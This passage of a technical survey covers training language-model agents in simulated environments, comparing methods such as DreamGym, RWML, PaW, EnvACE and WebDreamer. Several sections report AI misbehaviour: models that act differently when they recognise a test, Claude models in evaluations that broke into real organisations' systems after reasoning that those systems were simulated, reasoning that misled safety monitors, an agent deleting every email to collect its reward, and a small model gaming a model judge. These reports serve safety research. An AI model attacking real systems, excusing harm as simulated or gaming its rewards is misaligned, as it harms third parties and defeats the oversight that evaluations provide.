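| Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO | +13.5% | −0.5% | +90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +15.4% | +7.1% | +59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +9.1% | +3.3% | +84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PPO | +10.2% | +4.5% | +99% |
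| Llama 3.1 8B, PPO | −0.5% | +0.5% | +127% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | +8.2% | −1.5% | +90% |

The improvement exceeds 40% in all six WebArena comparisons and is well below that in the other twelve, and the average over all 18 is 34%. On WebArena, the improvement is six to 11 extra tasks out of 165, and the baseline agents had trained on only four servers with faulty rewards. The real steps added almost nothing there, so the large percentages come from simulated training and a very weak baseline.

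The WebShop result is better evidence for two-stage training, because agents trained this way usually beat those trained only in the real environment while taking one sixteenth as many real steps. Chen and colleagues also report that agents training in simulation improved faster over the first 40 updates and fluctuated less.

The figure of less than 10% is correct for the agent's own steps, because it takes 5,000 and the baseline takes 80,000. Including the recordings used to train the simulator, the total is 41,000 to 57,000 real steps per environment, or 51% to 71% of the baseline's.

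Two further baselines would have shown what the simulator contributes. One agent would take the 5,000 real steps with no earlier training, and another would first imitate recorded trajectories and then take the same number of real steps. On WebShop, imitation alone reached only 32% to 35%, so simulated training clearly made better use of the recordings. On ALFWorld, imitation reached 61.7%, 68.0% and 71.8% for the three agents, while simulated training with GRPO reached 62.1%, 66.3% and 71.0%. Imitation might therefore have prepared agents for the real stage on ALFWorld just as well, without a simulator.

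Chen and colleagues also tested whether skills carry over between environments. Agents that practised on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than agents that had learned by imitation on WebArena, and the same was true in the other direction. The WebArena baseline is weak, because the imitation agents solved only 5.5% to 7.3% of the tasks there. Performance dropped sharply when agents moved from websites to the ALFWorld household environment, so they seem to have learned general habits for using websites.

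### Where a gap can open

A simulator that returns a sensible result for every well-formed call gives the agent no practice with timeouts or broken services. In the AgentRobustBench experiments, training on clean examples made a model worse at handling runtime errors, which suggests that training in such a simulator can also do harm. This evidence is indirect because the experiments used no simulator.

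Delays are a separate problem, because a simulator can return the result of an hour's work in seconds. Text can still represent waiting. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, each command to the simulated terminal includes a duration. In one example, the agent starts copying a code repository, then sends an empty command with a three-second wait, after which the progress messages appear. For graphical environments, however, the simulator's training data contains few clicks that take effect late, because *Qwen-AgentWorld* removed the recorded steps in which the screen had not changed. An agent trained against this simulator might press a slow "pay" button twice. This is a guess, since the benchmark scores don't separate slow responses from other difficulties.

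Yang suggests that a simulator should also predict how much time and computation each action would take. An agent could then learn to try quick experiments before starting one that takes hours. It has no incentive to learn this if training doesn't penalize waiting.

Simulated data is also tidier than real data. In the real stage, Chen and colleagues use a set of rules or a small fine-tuned model to convert the environment's output to the clean format of DreamGym's simulated pages, so the agent still doesn't see raw pages. This is a sensible design, but the results measure the agent and the converter together. A developer would have to run the converter in deployment too, and the agent wouldn't see anything the converter dropped, such as a warning banner on a page the converter wasn't built for. Chen and colleagues did not compare performance with and without the converter.

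An agent may also learn false facts that a simulated search engine invented, a risk that the Qwen team pointed out but did not measure. A simple test would be to collect false statements from the simulator's responses during training, then ask the versions of the agent from before and after training about them without a search tool. A rise in false answers would show that the agent had learned them from the simulator. The team's use of fictional worlds limits the damage, because few users will ask about invented settings such as a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars.

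Finally, actions in a simulation have no consequences beyond the reward. For example, an agent told to free up space in Bob's mailbox might delete every message. If the judge's conditions cover only free space, the agent receives the full reward, and training makes the deletion more likely. SynthAgent reduces the reward to zero for forbidden actions, but this protects only against actions that its designers thought to forbid. Code-backed environments have the same weakness, as do test copies of real software, where the deleted messages are real files but no one needs them.

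### Practising what rarely happens

Simulation can also narrow the gap between training and deployment, because a developer can ask for situations that real software seldom produces. One instruction in *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs a large software library, the download must finish normally and the unpacking must then fail for lack of space. Later commands must show that the disk is full and the downloaded file is still in the cache. Reproducing the fault on a real machine is possible but takes work for each variation, whereas the simulator needs only another paragraph of instructions.

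The agent's gain on MCPMark is the best evidence that such practice transfers, although the simulator's fuller instructions could also explain the gain. The AgentRobustBench experiments isolated the effect of altered examples and also showed an improvement.

A stronger reason to simulate is that some actions are dangerous. Yang recommends an accurate copy of the computer and the internet in which an agent can explore without causing harm. Yang also wants developers to test the agent in the simulator before deployment, then use the real-world responses it gets to improve both the agent and the simulator.

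What carries over to deployment also depends on the reward, though this is an argument and not an experimental result. If a simulated bank transfer goes to the wrong person, the agent learns to check the recipient only if the simulator shows the error and the judge penalises it. Without a penalty, practice could teach the agent that transfers need no checking.

### Whether agents can tell a test from real use

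A test predicts behaviour in deployment only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Some language models can recognise when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It would then misbehave in only 2% of tests.

The concern affects current safety assessments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect bad behaviour. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results.

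Language-model simulators could make it easier for an agent to recognize a simulation, because they leave clues that real software doesn't, such as an order that returns to "delivered" after a refund. An agent that trains on thousands of such trajectories could learn what simulated text looks like. Higher scores on real benchmarks don't show whether it uses that knowledge to behave differently in simulation.

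The opposite mistake, treating real systems as simulated, can do more immediate harm.

### Live systems taken for part of an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. All of this happened in evaluations, without the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's released models.

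For the first three incidents, Anthropic read the models' reasoning and restarted the models from points partway through each run, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether they would act differently.

| Model | What its reasoning stated about the systems | What it did | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs | Continued much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
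| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated, despite early doubts | Continued, and its harmful code ran on 15 outside systems | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | They were a replica of the whole internet, and later that they were real | Stopped once it concluded that they were real | Continued in most reruns |

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. The models had been told there was no internet, so they "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones. At one point in its reasoning, Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then cited the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged.

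By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It now describes the reasoning as biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. It also regrets using the models' stated beliefs to make strong claims about what they actually believed.

Several findings support the change. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to read them as coming from real systems. Clearer evidence led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity provided weak support as well.

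Opus 4.7 recognised that a company's system was real but assumed it had permission to attack the system because the company had the same name as the fictional target. For this model, believing it had permission mattered more than recognising that the system was real.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the test. An agent might write such a statement because it recognised the simulation or as an excuse, and the replication can't distinguish the two.

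The excuse that an environment is simulated can also mislead other models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### A hypothesis about simulated training

Training in simulated environments might cause such behaviour, but this is conjecture. When a simulator contradicts itself, an agent could carry on regardless and still earn a reward. After many such attempts, it might treat any odd sign as a flaw in the simulation. It would also have no experience of its actions hurting anyone.

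This remains a hypothesis. Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and found no single one. It found biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not increase during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment training environments reduced the behaviour on a separate test, but that comparison varied the amount of alignment training, not whether the model interacted with a simulator or real software. The prompt also told the models that they were in a simulation, which is a simpler and at least partial explanation of the incidents.

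A controlled experiment could use the water-bottle shop and wouldn't involve any attacks:

1. Start with one model and make three copies. Train the first against a language-model simulator and the second against the running shop software, with the same tasks, judge and number of updates. Leave the third as it is. Repeat the training several times, since results vary between runs.
2. Put each copy in a sealed test shop, with a prompt that calls the session a rehearsal and asks it to process a batch of card charges.
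3. Add signs that the charges are real, from weak to strong. A bank reference might appear first, then a customer who complains that money has left her account, and finally a notice that the shop is live.
4. Record when each copy stops and asks for confirmation. Repeat the test with a prompt that doesn't mention a rehearsal.

If the copy trained against the simulator carries on longer than the copy trained on software, the language-model simulator is the likely cause. If both carry on longer than the untrained copy, the cause is more likely reinforcement learning without consequences, which also happens in code-backed environments.

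If 30% of attempts continue past a given sign in one copy and 40% do in another, detecting the difference would take about 350 attempts per copy, at the usual thresholds of 5% significance and 80% power. If the rates were 30% and 50%, it would take about 90 per copy.

The test shop is a simulation, so a copy that ignores the signs may have correctly recognised this. That affects all the copies, though, so the differences between them would still be informative. The experimenters could also use Anthropic's method of showing a model single responses without context. If a copy judges the responses to be real in isolation but calls them simulated during the task, its problem is not an inability to recognise real responses.

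To test a remedy, a fourth copy could train in the same simulator as the first, but with the judge penalising any action outside the task's permitted scope, even though such actions harm nobody in the simulation.

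## Training one network to act and to predict its environment

Simulated training normally uses two models, one that acts and one that writes the environment's responses. A developer can instead train the agent itself to predict those responses. An agent that can predict that a shop will reject the return of an undelivered order doesn't have to file the return to find out. Researchers have added this training before or while the agent learns to act, and one team has used a single model as both agent and environment.

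### Prediction as a warm-up

*Qwen-AgentWorld* separates training a model to predict its environment from training it to act. The Qwen team took an in-house 35-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a simulator and gave it only the reinforcement learning stage of its simulator training. The model practised predicting recorded responses and never called a tool during this stage. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

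| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch, item F1 | Compiling tables from the web | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | Digital chores | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench | Digital chores | 39.76 | 49.43 |
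| BFCL v4 | Calling tools | 62.29 | 71.25 |

Most surprisingly, predicting responses without any practice at searching helped the model about as much as 60 steps of training with a live search engine, which had brought its score to 45.6.

The team counts the last three benchmarks as outside the warm-up's domains. This is less clear for BFCL, because the simulator data include MCP sessions, in which every action is a JSON tool call.

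A bigger problem is that the experiment has no control run. The starting model had been through only general pretraining and supervised tuning, so almost any reinforcement learning might have improved it. After the warm-up, it scored nearly the same as the finished Qwen3.5-35B, which scores 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench. Ordinary training may therefore improve the starting model as much as the warm-up did.

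### Rewarding a prediction for its meaning

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that used smaller models and did include controls. In its method, RWML, the agent first attempts each task several times in the benchmark's real environment. Each turn becomes a training example containing the history, the action and the environment's response. The model then learns by GRPO to reason about the action and predict the response.

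The reward for a predicted response $\hat{s}$ depends on its distance from the real response $s$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big) < \delta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$E$ is an off-the-shelf embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. The threshold $\delta$ is 0.2 in the household environment ALFWorld. A prediction can earn the reward in completely different words, so the reward does not encourage the model to memorise the environment's phrasing.

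This measure is weak on structured records. Yu and colleagues note that one missing field or value may barely change the embedding, so an order marked "delivered" and the same order marked "return requested" could have almost identical embeddings. For τ²-Bench they therefore score tool responses by word overlap and use embeddings only for the customer's replies. They also replace the values in the database with their types, so the model learns that a lookup returns a customer number without learning any customer's actual number.

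Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for any well-formed prediction | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Imitation of the recorded responses | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction, with a model judge giving pass or fail | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Prediction, with a model judge giving partial credit | 3.6 | 33.7 |
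| Prediction, with RWML's reward | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task rewards only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then task rewards | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML did as well on τ²-Bench as training with task rewards, even though it never rewards the agent for solving a task. The control that rewards any well-formed prediction used the same data and the same amount of training, so the improvement comes from learning to predict correctly. Adding task rewards after RWML gave the best results on both benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, this scored 5.7 points higher than task rewards alone, a difference of about six tasks if the test set has 100, as the percentages suggest.

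The model judge was Qwen3-235B, far larger than the models it judged. Yu and colleagues found that it sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no understanding of the environment, and the 7B model learned to write such predictions. Stronger models were less prone to this.

A model could also exploit an embedding reward, so Yu and colleagues paid two people to check predictions without knowing which model had made them. A prediction counted as correct only if it contained everything that mattered for the task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench.

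The remaining errors can matter. In one published example, the agent has to find a knife, and the trained model predicts that the agent will see one on the countertop. The only knives actually there are two butter knives.

Better prediction also reduced the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench, such as calls with invented tool names or wrong arguments, from 24.9% to 8.8%. Much of what the model learned may simply be which calls fail.

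### Learning to predict while learning to act

Ordinary GRPO training adjusts the probabilities of the agent's own actions and uses the environment's responses only as context. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, make use of those responses as well. Their method, PaW, adds a second term to the loss for each group $g$ of attempts at a task:

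$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \lambda_g = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar{R}_g}{R_{\max}}\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalises poor predictions of the environment's next response. $\bar{R}_g$ is the group's average reward, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If one of four attempts succeeds, the prediction term has a weight of 0.75. If all four fail, it has a weight of 1. The model learns nothing through GRPO from a group of failures, but it can still learn from them through the prediction term, because a failed attempt shows what the environment does just as well as a successful one.

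Language models usually learn to predict text with a cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit has size $1-p$, so it is largest for tokens that nobody could predict, such as the digits of a random order number. PaW instead uses the loss $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$. This reduces the gradient from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, but only from 0.85 to 0.13 for one with probability 0.15. PaW ignores tokens that already have a probability above 0.2. It also skips the quarter of turns in which the agent was surest of its action, since these are often repetitive.

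Lu and colleagues tested the method and several variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with responses shuffled among the actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| PaW with random tokens as responses | 69.8 | 60.8 |
| PaW with ordinary cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.2 |

The shuffled variant is a good control because it trains on the same text for the same number of updates, but with responses that no longer follow from the actions. Most of the gain disappears with shuffling, so the model must be learning what its actions lead to. The extra loss added about 2% to the training time.

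The gains shrink with stronger agents, to 3.0 and 4.0 points for a 7B model, and to under one point when GRPO agents answer questions with a search engine. Search results depend mostly on facts about the world, so an agent may have less to learn about how its queries change the results.

In Lu and colleagues' most striking result, PaW raised a Llama 3.2 3B agent's score on WebShop from 4.0% to 62.2%. With GRPO alone, the agent had almost no successful attempts to learn from. But under different settings, Chen and colleagues, who built DreamGym, reached 62.1% on WebShop with a Llama 3.2 3B agent using GRPO alone. PaW's 58-point gain therefore probably reflects recovery from a failed run rather than its usual benefit.

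Evidence on the choice of loss is mixed. The Qwen team reports that Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a cross-entropy loss on terminal output in a system called ECHO and roughly doubled an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Lu and colleagues' agents did worse with the same kind of loss than with no prediction loss. The results may differ because terminal output contains fewer unpredictable details than a page of product names.

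### Predictions inside the reasoning

PaW's predictions affect the weights but never appear in the text the agent writes. *Dyna-Think* (2025) and *Dyna-Mind* (2025) include predictions, in ordinary language, in the reasoning the agent writes before each action. In the water-bottle task, the agent might write that the return call would fail because the order is still in transit, then tell Mei Davis to wait instead of making the call. The survey by Li and colleagues places Dyna-Think among models of digital environments, such as websites and software, and Dyna-Mind among models of physical ones, such as simulated households.

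Recordings contain no such reasoning, so it must come from elsewhere. Dyna-Think learns by imitating expert trajectories or data written by a stronger model. Yu and colleagues developed RWML partly to remove this dependence. The RWML paper's first two authors also led both Dyna papers.

They also reproduced a training method that they trace partly to Dyna-Think. A stronger model compares an expert's action with worse alternatives and writes out the reasoning, and the agent learns to imitate both the reasoning and the action. This agent solved 83.3% of the ALFWorld tasks and 45.0% of the τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 82.5% and 43.7% for an agent that imitated only the expert's actions. These differences of about a point are within the variation between runs.

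### One model in both roles

*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without an external environment. One model writes a tool call, writes the tool's response under a different prompt, then continues as the agent. Xu and colleagues call this world rehearsal. When the attempt ends, a judge scores it against the task's requirements, and the reward trains the model in both roles. TRUSTEE also used Qwen3-8B to simulate tools for a Qwen3-8B agent, but kept the simulator's weights fixed.

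Each output, whether a tool call or an imagined response, gets the advantage

$$A = R_i - \mu_r,$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of the attempt and $\mu_r$ is the average reward over all outputs in the same role across the group. The two roles have separate averages, but every output inherits the reward of its attempt, so the averages differ only when attempts have different lengths.

In testing, the trained 8B agent used the benchmarks' own tools. It scored 36.7 on τ²-Bench, compared with 30.0 for the original model, and 46.0 on BFCL, compared with 44.0. Its airline and retail scores on τ²-Bench rose, but its telecom score fell from 20.8 to 17.3. A 4B agent's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 37.3 to 29.6 after training.

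Xu and colleagues argue that sharing weights between the roles matters because the model can use what it learns as the environment when it acts as the agent. A version with separate weights scored 35.5 on τ²-Bench, only 1.2 points below the shared version, and that gap could easily be chance. Standard GRPO scored 31.2, but Xu and colleagues don't describe what answered the tool calls in that run, so its lower score is hard to interpret.

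The published prompt for the environment role resembles Simia's, including the format check and the reuse of earlier true results. It also tells the model to reject calls that name an unknown tool or have arguments of the wrong type. Xu and colleagues present this prompt for rehearsals at test time, and the training prompt is presumably similar. These rules keep the format correct and tie some of the facts to earlier true results. Training does not otherwise compare imagined responses with real ones, and Xu and colleagues never measure how accurate the responses are.

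The reward can even favor inaccurate predictions. Suppose the agent guesses Mei Davis's order number in all four attempts at a task. In two of them the environment role returns an error, as the real shop would, and the attempt fails. In the other two it invents an order, and the attempt succeeds. If the attempts are equally long, the average reward is 0.5, so the invented orders get an advantage of +0.5 and the accurate errors get −0.5. The update makes the model more likely to guess and, in the environment role, to accept a guess. An agent can also exploit a frozen simulator, but that simulator doesn't become easier to exploit during training.

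The agent improved on real tools, so the imagined responses did not drift far enough to ruin it in 470 updates, though longer training would be a harder test.

Real responses would be a more reliable safeguard. In SPA, which the survey by Li and colleagues describes, the model also predicts states as it acts, but the system replaces the predicted states with true observations from the environment. This requires a real environment, and Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid needing one. Replaying a sample of the imagined tool calls in τ²-Bench and counting how many imagined responses match the real ones would be a check that needs fewer real responses.

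### Whether the agents predict before they act

The Qwen team believes its warm-up helps because the agent learns to simulate the result of an action in its reasoning and to change its plan before acting. One task asks the agent to set up a mailing list, but the mail server keeps rejecting messages to the list. Before the warm-up, the model predicted that changing how the server routes mail would be enough, and it tried variations on this until time ran out. After the warm-up, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before checking the routing. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients and completed the task.

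To check whether this was typical, the team collected the turns on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction, and compared each prediction with the terminal's output. Before the warm-up, when the model had no training in prediction, 69.9% of its predictions were correct, compared with 78.3% afterwards. The figures cover only turns that contained a prediction, so they don't show whether the warm-up made predictions more common.

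They may not even show that the model became better at predicting, because each version of the model chose what to predict. Suppose the model gets 90% of routine predictions right and 40% of hard ones. If 60% of its predictions are routine, its accuracy is 70%. If that share rises to 76%, its accuracy rises to 78%, although the model has not improved on either kind. Asking both versions to predict the same set of responses would remove this problem. RWML's tests did this, and accuracy rose by far more.

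An agent may predict its environment correctly and act well without basing the action on the prediction. The Qwen team cites Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that current agents fail to use world models as tools for planning ahead. Researchers could test whether an agent uses its predictions by replacing a correct prediction in its reasoning with a wrong one and seeing whether the next action changes.

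In the closest existing test, by Xu and colleagues, the EnvACE agent privately rehearses a task with imagined responses before it acts once in the real environment. With two independent rehearsals, its average score over τ²-Bench and BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 36.7 to 40.9. When the original Qwen3-8B imagined the responses instead, the average was 36.8, so better rehearsals seem to lead to better actions.

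However, the agent in this experiment sampled its actions at a temperature of 1.0, while Xu and colleagues' main experiments used 0.6. At 0.6, the same agent averages 41.0 on these two tests without any rehearsal, so two rehearsals only made up for the more random sampling. With five rehearsals, the agent scored 40.6 on τ²-Bench and 49.5 on the multi-turn tasks, each about four points above its score at 0.6 without rehearsal. All the rehearsal results come from single runs.

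An agent trained with PaW doesn't explicitly predict its environment's responses when it is in use, but it still outperforms an agent trained without PaW. Its weights hold what it learned about the environment, and this directly affects its choice of action.

The warm-up may have worked as general training, and prediction of the environment may have been incidental. Predicting what a terminal or a hospital's software will return takes knowledge, careful reasoning and attention to a long history. The Qwen team also says this, and calls these abilities foundational to agents.

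The BFCL results are some evidence against this. The warm-up removed 48% of the errors on tasks that use web search and 25% of those on multi-turn tasks, but only 8% to 11% of the errors on single-turn calls. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned about environments, because knowing how an environment responds helps most when the agent has to act on the response. However, better general reasoning could also help more on longer tasks, and the BFCL figures come from one run.

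The smaller studies give clearer evidence that the gains in agent scores don't come from better general ability. After RWML training on τ²-Bench, Qwen3-8B's agent score rose by 6.9 points, while its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge were unchanged or slightly lower. Qwen2.5-7B lost up to four points on such tests after training on ALFWorld. PaW's results with shuffled responses also support this conclusion.

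Neither result shows whether learning to predict environments is what helped the Qwen team's model, which is larger and trained on seven kinds of environment. The team could test this by repeating the warm-up with the recorded responses shuffled among the actions, and again with the same number of updates on ordinary reasoning problems. If the model trained on reasoning problems gained as much on the seven benchmarks as the original, the benefit would have little to do with predicting environments.

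## Is an agent trained in simulation model-based or model-free?

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish model-based agents, which use a model of their environment to plan, from model-free agents, which learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A model in this sense is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A planning agent can adjust as soon as its model changes, while a model-free agent usually has to fail a few times first.

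Suppose a shop agent practised returns like Mei Davis's against a simulator. After training, its developer deletes the simulator and connects the agent to the real order system. Whether this agent is model-based depends on whether the term describes how it trained, what runs during deployment, or what its network has learned.

### How the agent trained

In reinforcement learning, planning means any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to compare possible actions just before it acts, as a chess program does before every move. Background planning happens earlier and improves the policy in general, so the agent can later act without consulting the model. Dyna's practice on remembered maze steps was background planning.

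Simulated training is background planning too, because it uses a model, the simulator, to improve a policy. By this criterion the shop agent is model-based. It is even purely model-based under the scheme that *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) uses to compare algorithms. The paper's general algorithm alternates real steps with $P$ updates on experience from a model. It is model-free if $P = 0$, and purely model-based if $P > 0$ and the agent learns nothing directly from the real steps. The agents in Simia and TRUSTEE take no real steps during reinforcement learning.

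One objection to calling the agent model-based is that GRPO is a model-free algorithm, and it works the same way whether the responses come from a simulator or a real shop. The agent never queries the simulator about an action before deciding whether to take it. For the agent, the simulator is the environment. Roboticists who train a robot this way in a physics simulator usually call the method model-free.

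Counting practice on any imitation as planning would also make nearly every agent trained outside live use model-based, so the label would distinguish very little. For example, τ-bench uses a program that imitates a shop, and WebArena uses copies of websites. Yang separates hand-written simulators from world models learned from data, which would limit the label to agents trained in learned models. But a chess program that searches ahead is a standard example of planning, and it uses a hand-written model, the rules of chess.

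### What runs when the agent works

Once the simulator is removed, the shop agent reads the conversation and writes its next action. No separate model predicts the action's effects, so the agent is model-free by this criterion.

WebDreamer is a web agent that keeps its simulator. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built it because many actions on real websites, such as submitting an order, can't be undone. An agent that tries several actions on the site itself and then backtracks needs a copy that it can reset. WebDreamer tries them in simulation instead:

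1. GPT-4o proposes several actions for the current page, and a further prompt removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a simulator describes in a few words how the page would change.
3. GPT-4o gives each predicted outcome 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. The system averages the scores over several simulations.
4. The agent takes the best action on the real site, reads the new page and starts again.

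The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on resettable copies of three sites, and the other two tests have 100 and 104 tasks on real websites. Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that Gu and colleagues trained as a simulator on 3.1 million web interactions.

| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
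| Tree search on the site itself | 26.2 | not feasible | not feasible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

With GPT-4o as the simulator, lookahead helped the agent complete about 14, 11 and five more tasks in three comparisons. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all three are positive. A shopping task took 88 seconds without lookahead, 179 with WebDreamer and 786 with tree search.

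Gu and colleagues also had the scoring model judge the proposed actions directly, with no simulation. This helped only a little, so the predictions seem to matter. Looking two or three steps ahead worked better than no lookahead but worse than looking one step ahead. In the longer simulations, the model tended to propose a useful next action even when it wasn't available on the predicted page, so every option looked promising.

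A language-model agent can also look ahead without a separate simulator. If the shop agent predicts in its reasoning that a call would fail and does something else instead, it is planning at decision time with a model inside its own network. Deleting the simulator doesn't show whether the agent plans this way.

### What the network has learned

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous. Researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. This section uses it more narrowly to mean knowledge that lets the agent's network predict what will follow from an action. The network may have this knowledge without using it to choose actions.

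GRPO alone doesn't train the shop agent to predict the environment's responses, but the agent could have predictive knowledge from pretraining on text about shops and software. It could also learn some indirectly, since an action often earns a reward only if it fits what the environment does next. The survey by Li and colleagues describes many language-model agents as "largely reactive", meaning that they go from observation to action with no explicit model of how the environment changes. We won't know whether the shop agent is reactive in this sense until someone tests it.

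The next table applies the three criteria to four cases.

| Case | Example | How it trained | What runs when it works | What the network has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator discarded | Simia, TRUSTEE, DreamGym | Model-based | Model-free, apart from any predictions in its reasoning | Unknown |
| Simulator kept for lookahead | WebDreamer | The agent had no further training | Model-based | The simulator predicts, whatever the agent's own network can do |
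| One network acts and predicts | EnvACE | Model-based | Model-based only if it rehearses before acting | It has practised predicting, but its accuracy is unmeasured |
| No simulator | Search agents trained with Google | Model-free | Model-free, apart from any predictions in its reasoning | Unknown |

The first and last cases differ only in their training. Someone given both finished agents without their training records might not be able to tell which was which.

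### Stored experience as a model

Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that some standard model-free methods already plan, which makes the distinction less clear. Their main example is DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari video games. It stores its past steps and keeps learning from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. In a predictable environment, looking up what followed a stored state and action gives the same answer as an accurate model. Learning from a step again also fits their definition of planning, because it uses more computation without new data. On this view, DQN resembles Dyna, with the stored steps serving as a crude model.

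The store has no data on actions that nobody tried, and it can't be used to look ahead from a new state. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expected a learned model to have little advantage over replay if it only generates steps from states the agent has already visited. They tested this on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, an agent that learned only from a neural model of each game. They used Rainbow, a version of DQN, adjusted for small amounts of data. It matched SimPLe's typical score after 70,000 real steps and was about 25% ahead after 100,000. SimPLe had used slightly more real steps than that, along with 15.2 million simulated steps, while Rainbow had used 3.2 million replayed steps.

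This result applies only partly to language-model simulators. A simulator trained on recordings, like DreamGym's, adds most when it responds to actions that the recordings don't contain. A general language model can also draw on information that isn't in any recording of the shop. GRPO learns from fresh attempts by the current agent, so it can't reuse old ones many times as DQN does.

Van Hasselt and colleagues' comparison of ways to use a model is more relevant. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a shortcut. An agent that uses the model only to choose actions walks to the shortcut, finds a wall, and now has the data to correct the model. An agent that learns from the imagined step instead updates its policy as if the shortcut were real. In their small grid worlds, looking ahead to choose actions helped, and searching deeper helped more. Learning from steps that the model imagined forwards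 worked less well, and it never reached the best policy when movement was partly random. An agent trained in simulation also learns from steps that a model imagines forwards, although a four-room grid is much simpler than a shop.

Learning of this kind can also become unstable, with the network's weights growing without limit. This has been proved for methods that update one value estimate from another. GRPO avoids this failure because it uses the reward for the whole attempt and has no value estimates, but it can still learn the wrong behavior from the simulator's incorrect responses.

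### Whether a capable agent must hold a model

A theorem might settle the third criterion without any test. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained.

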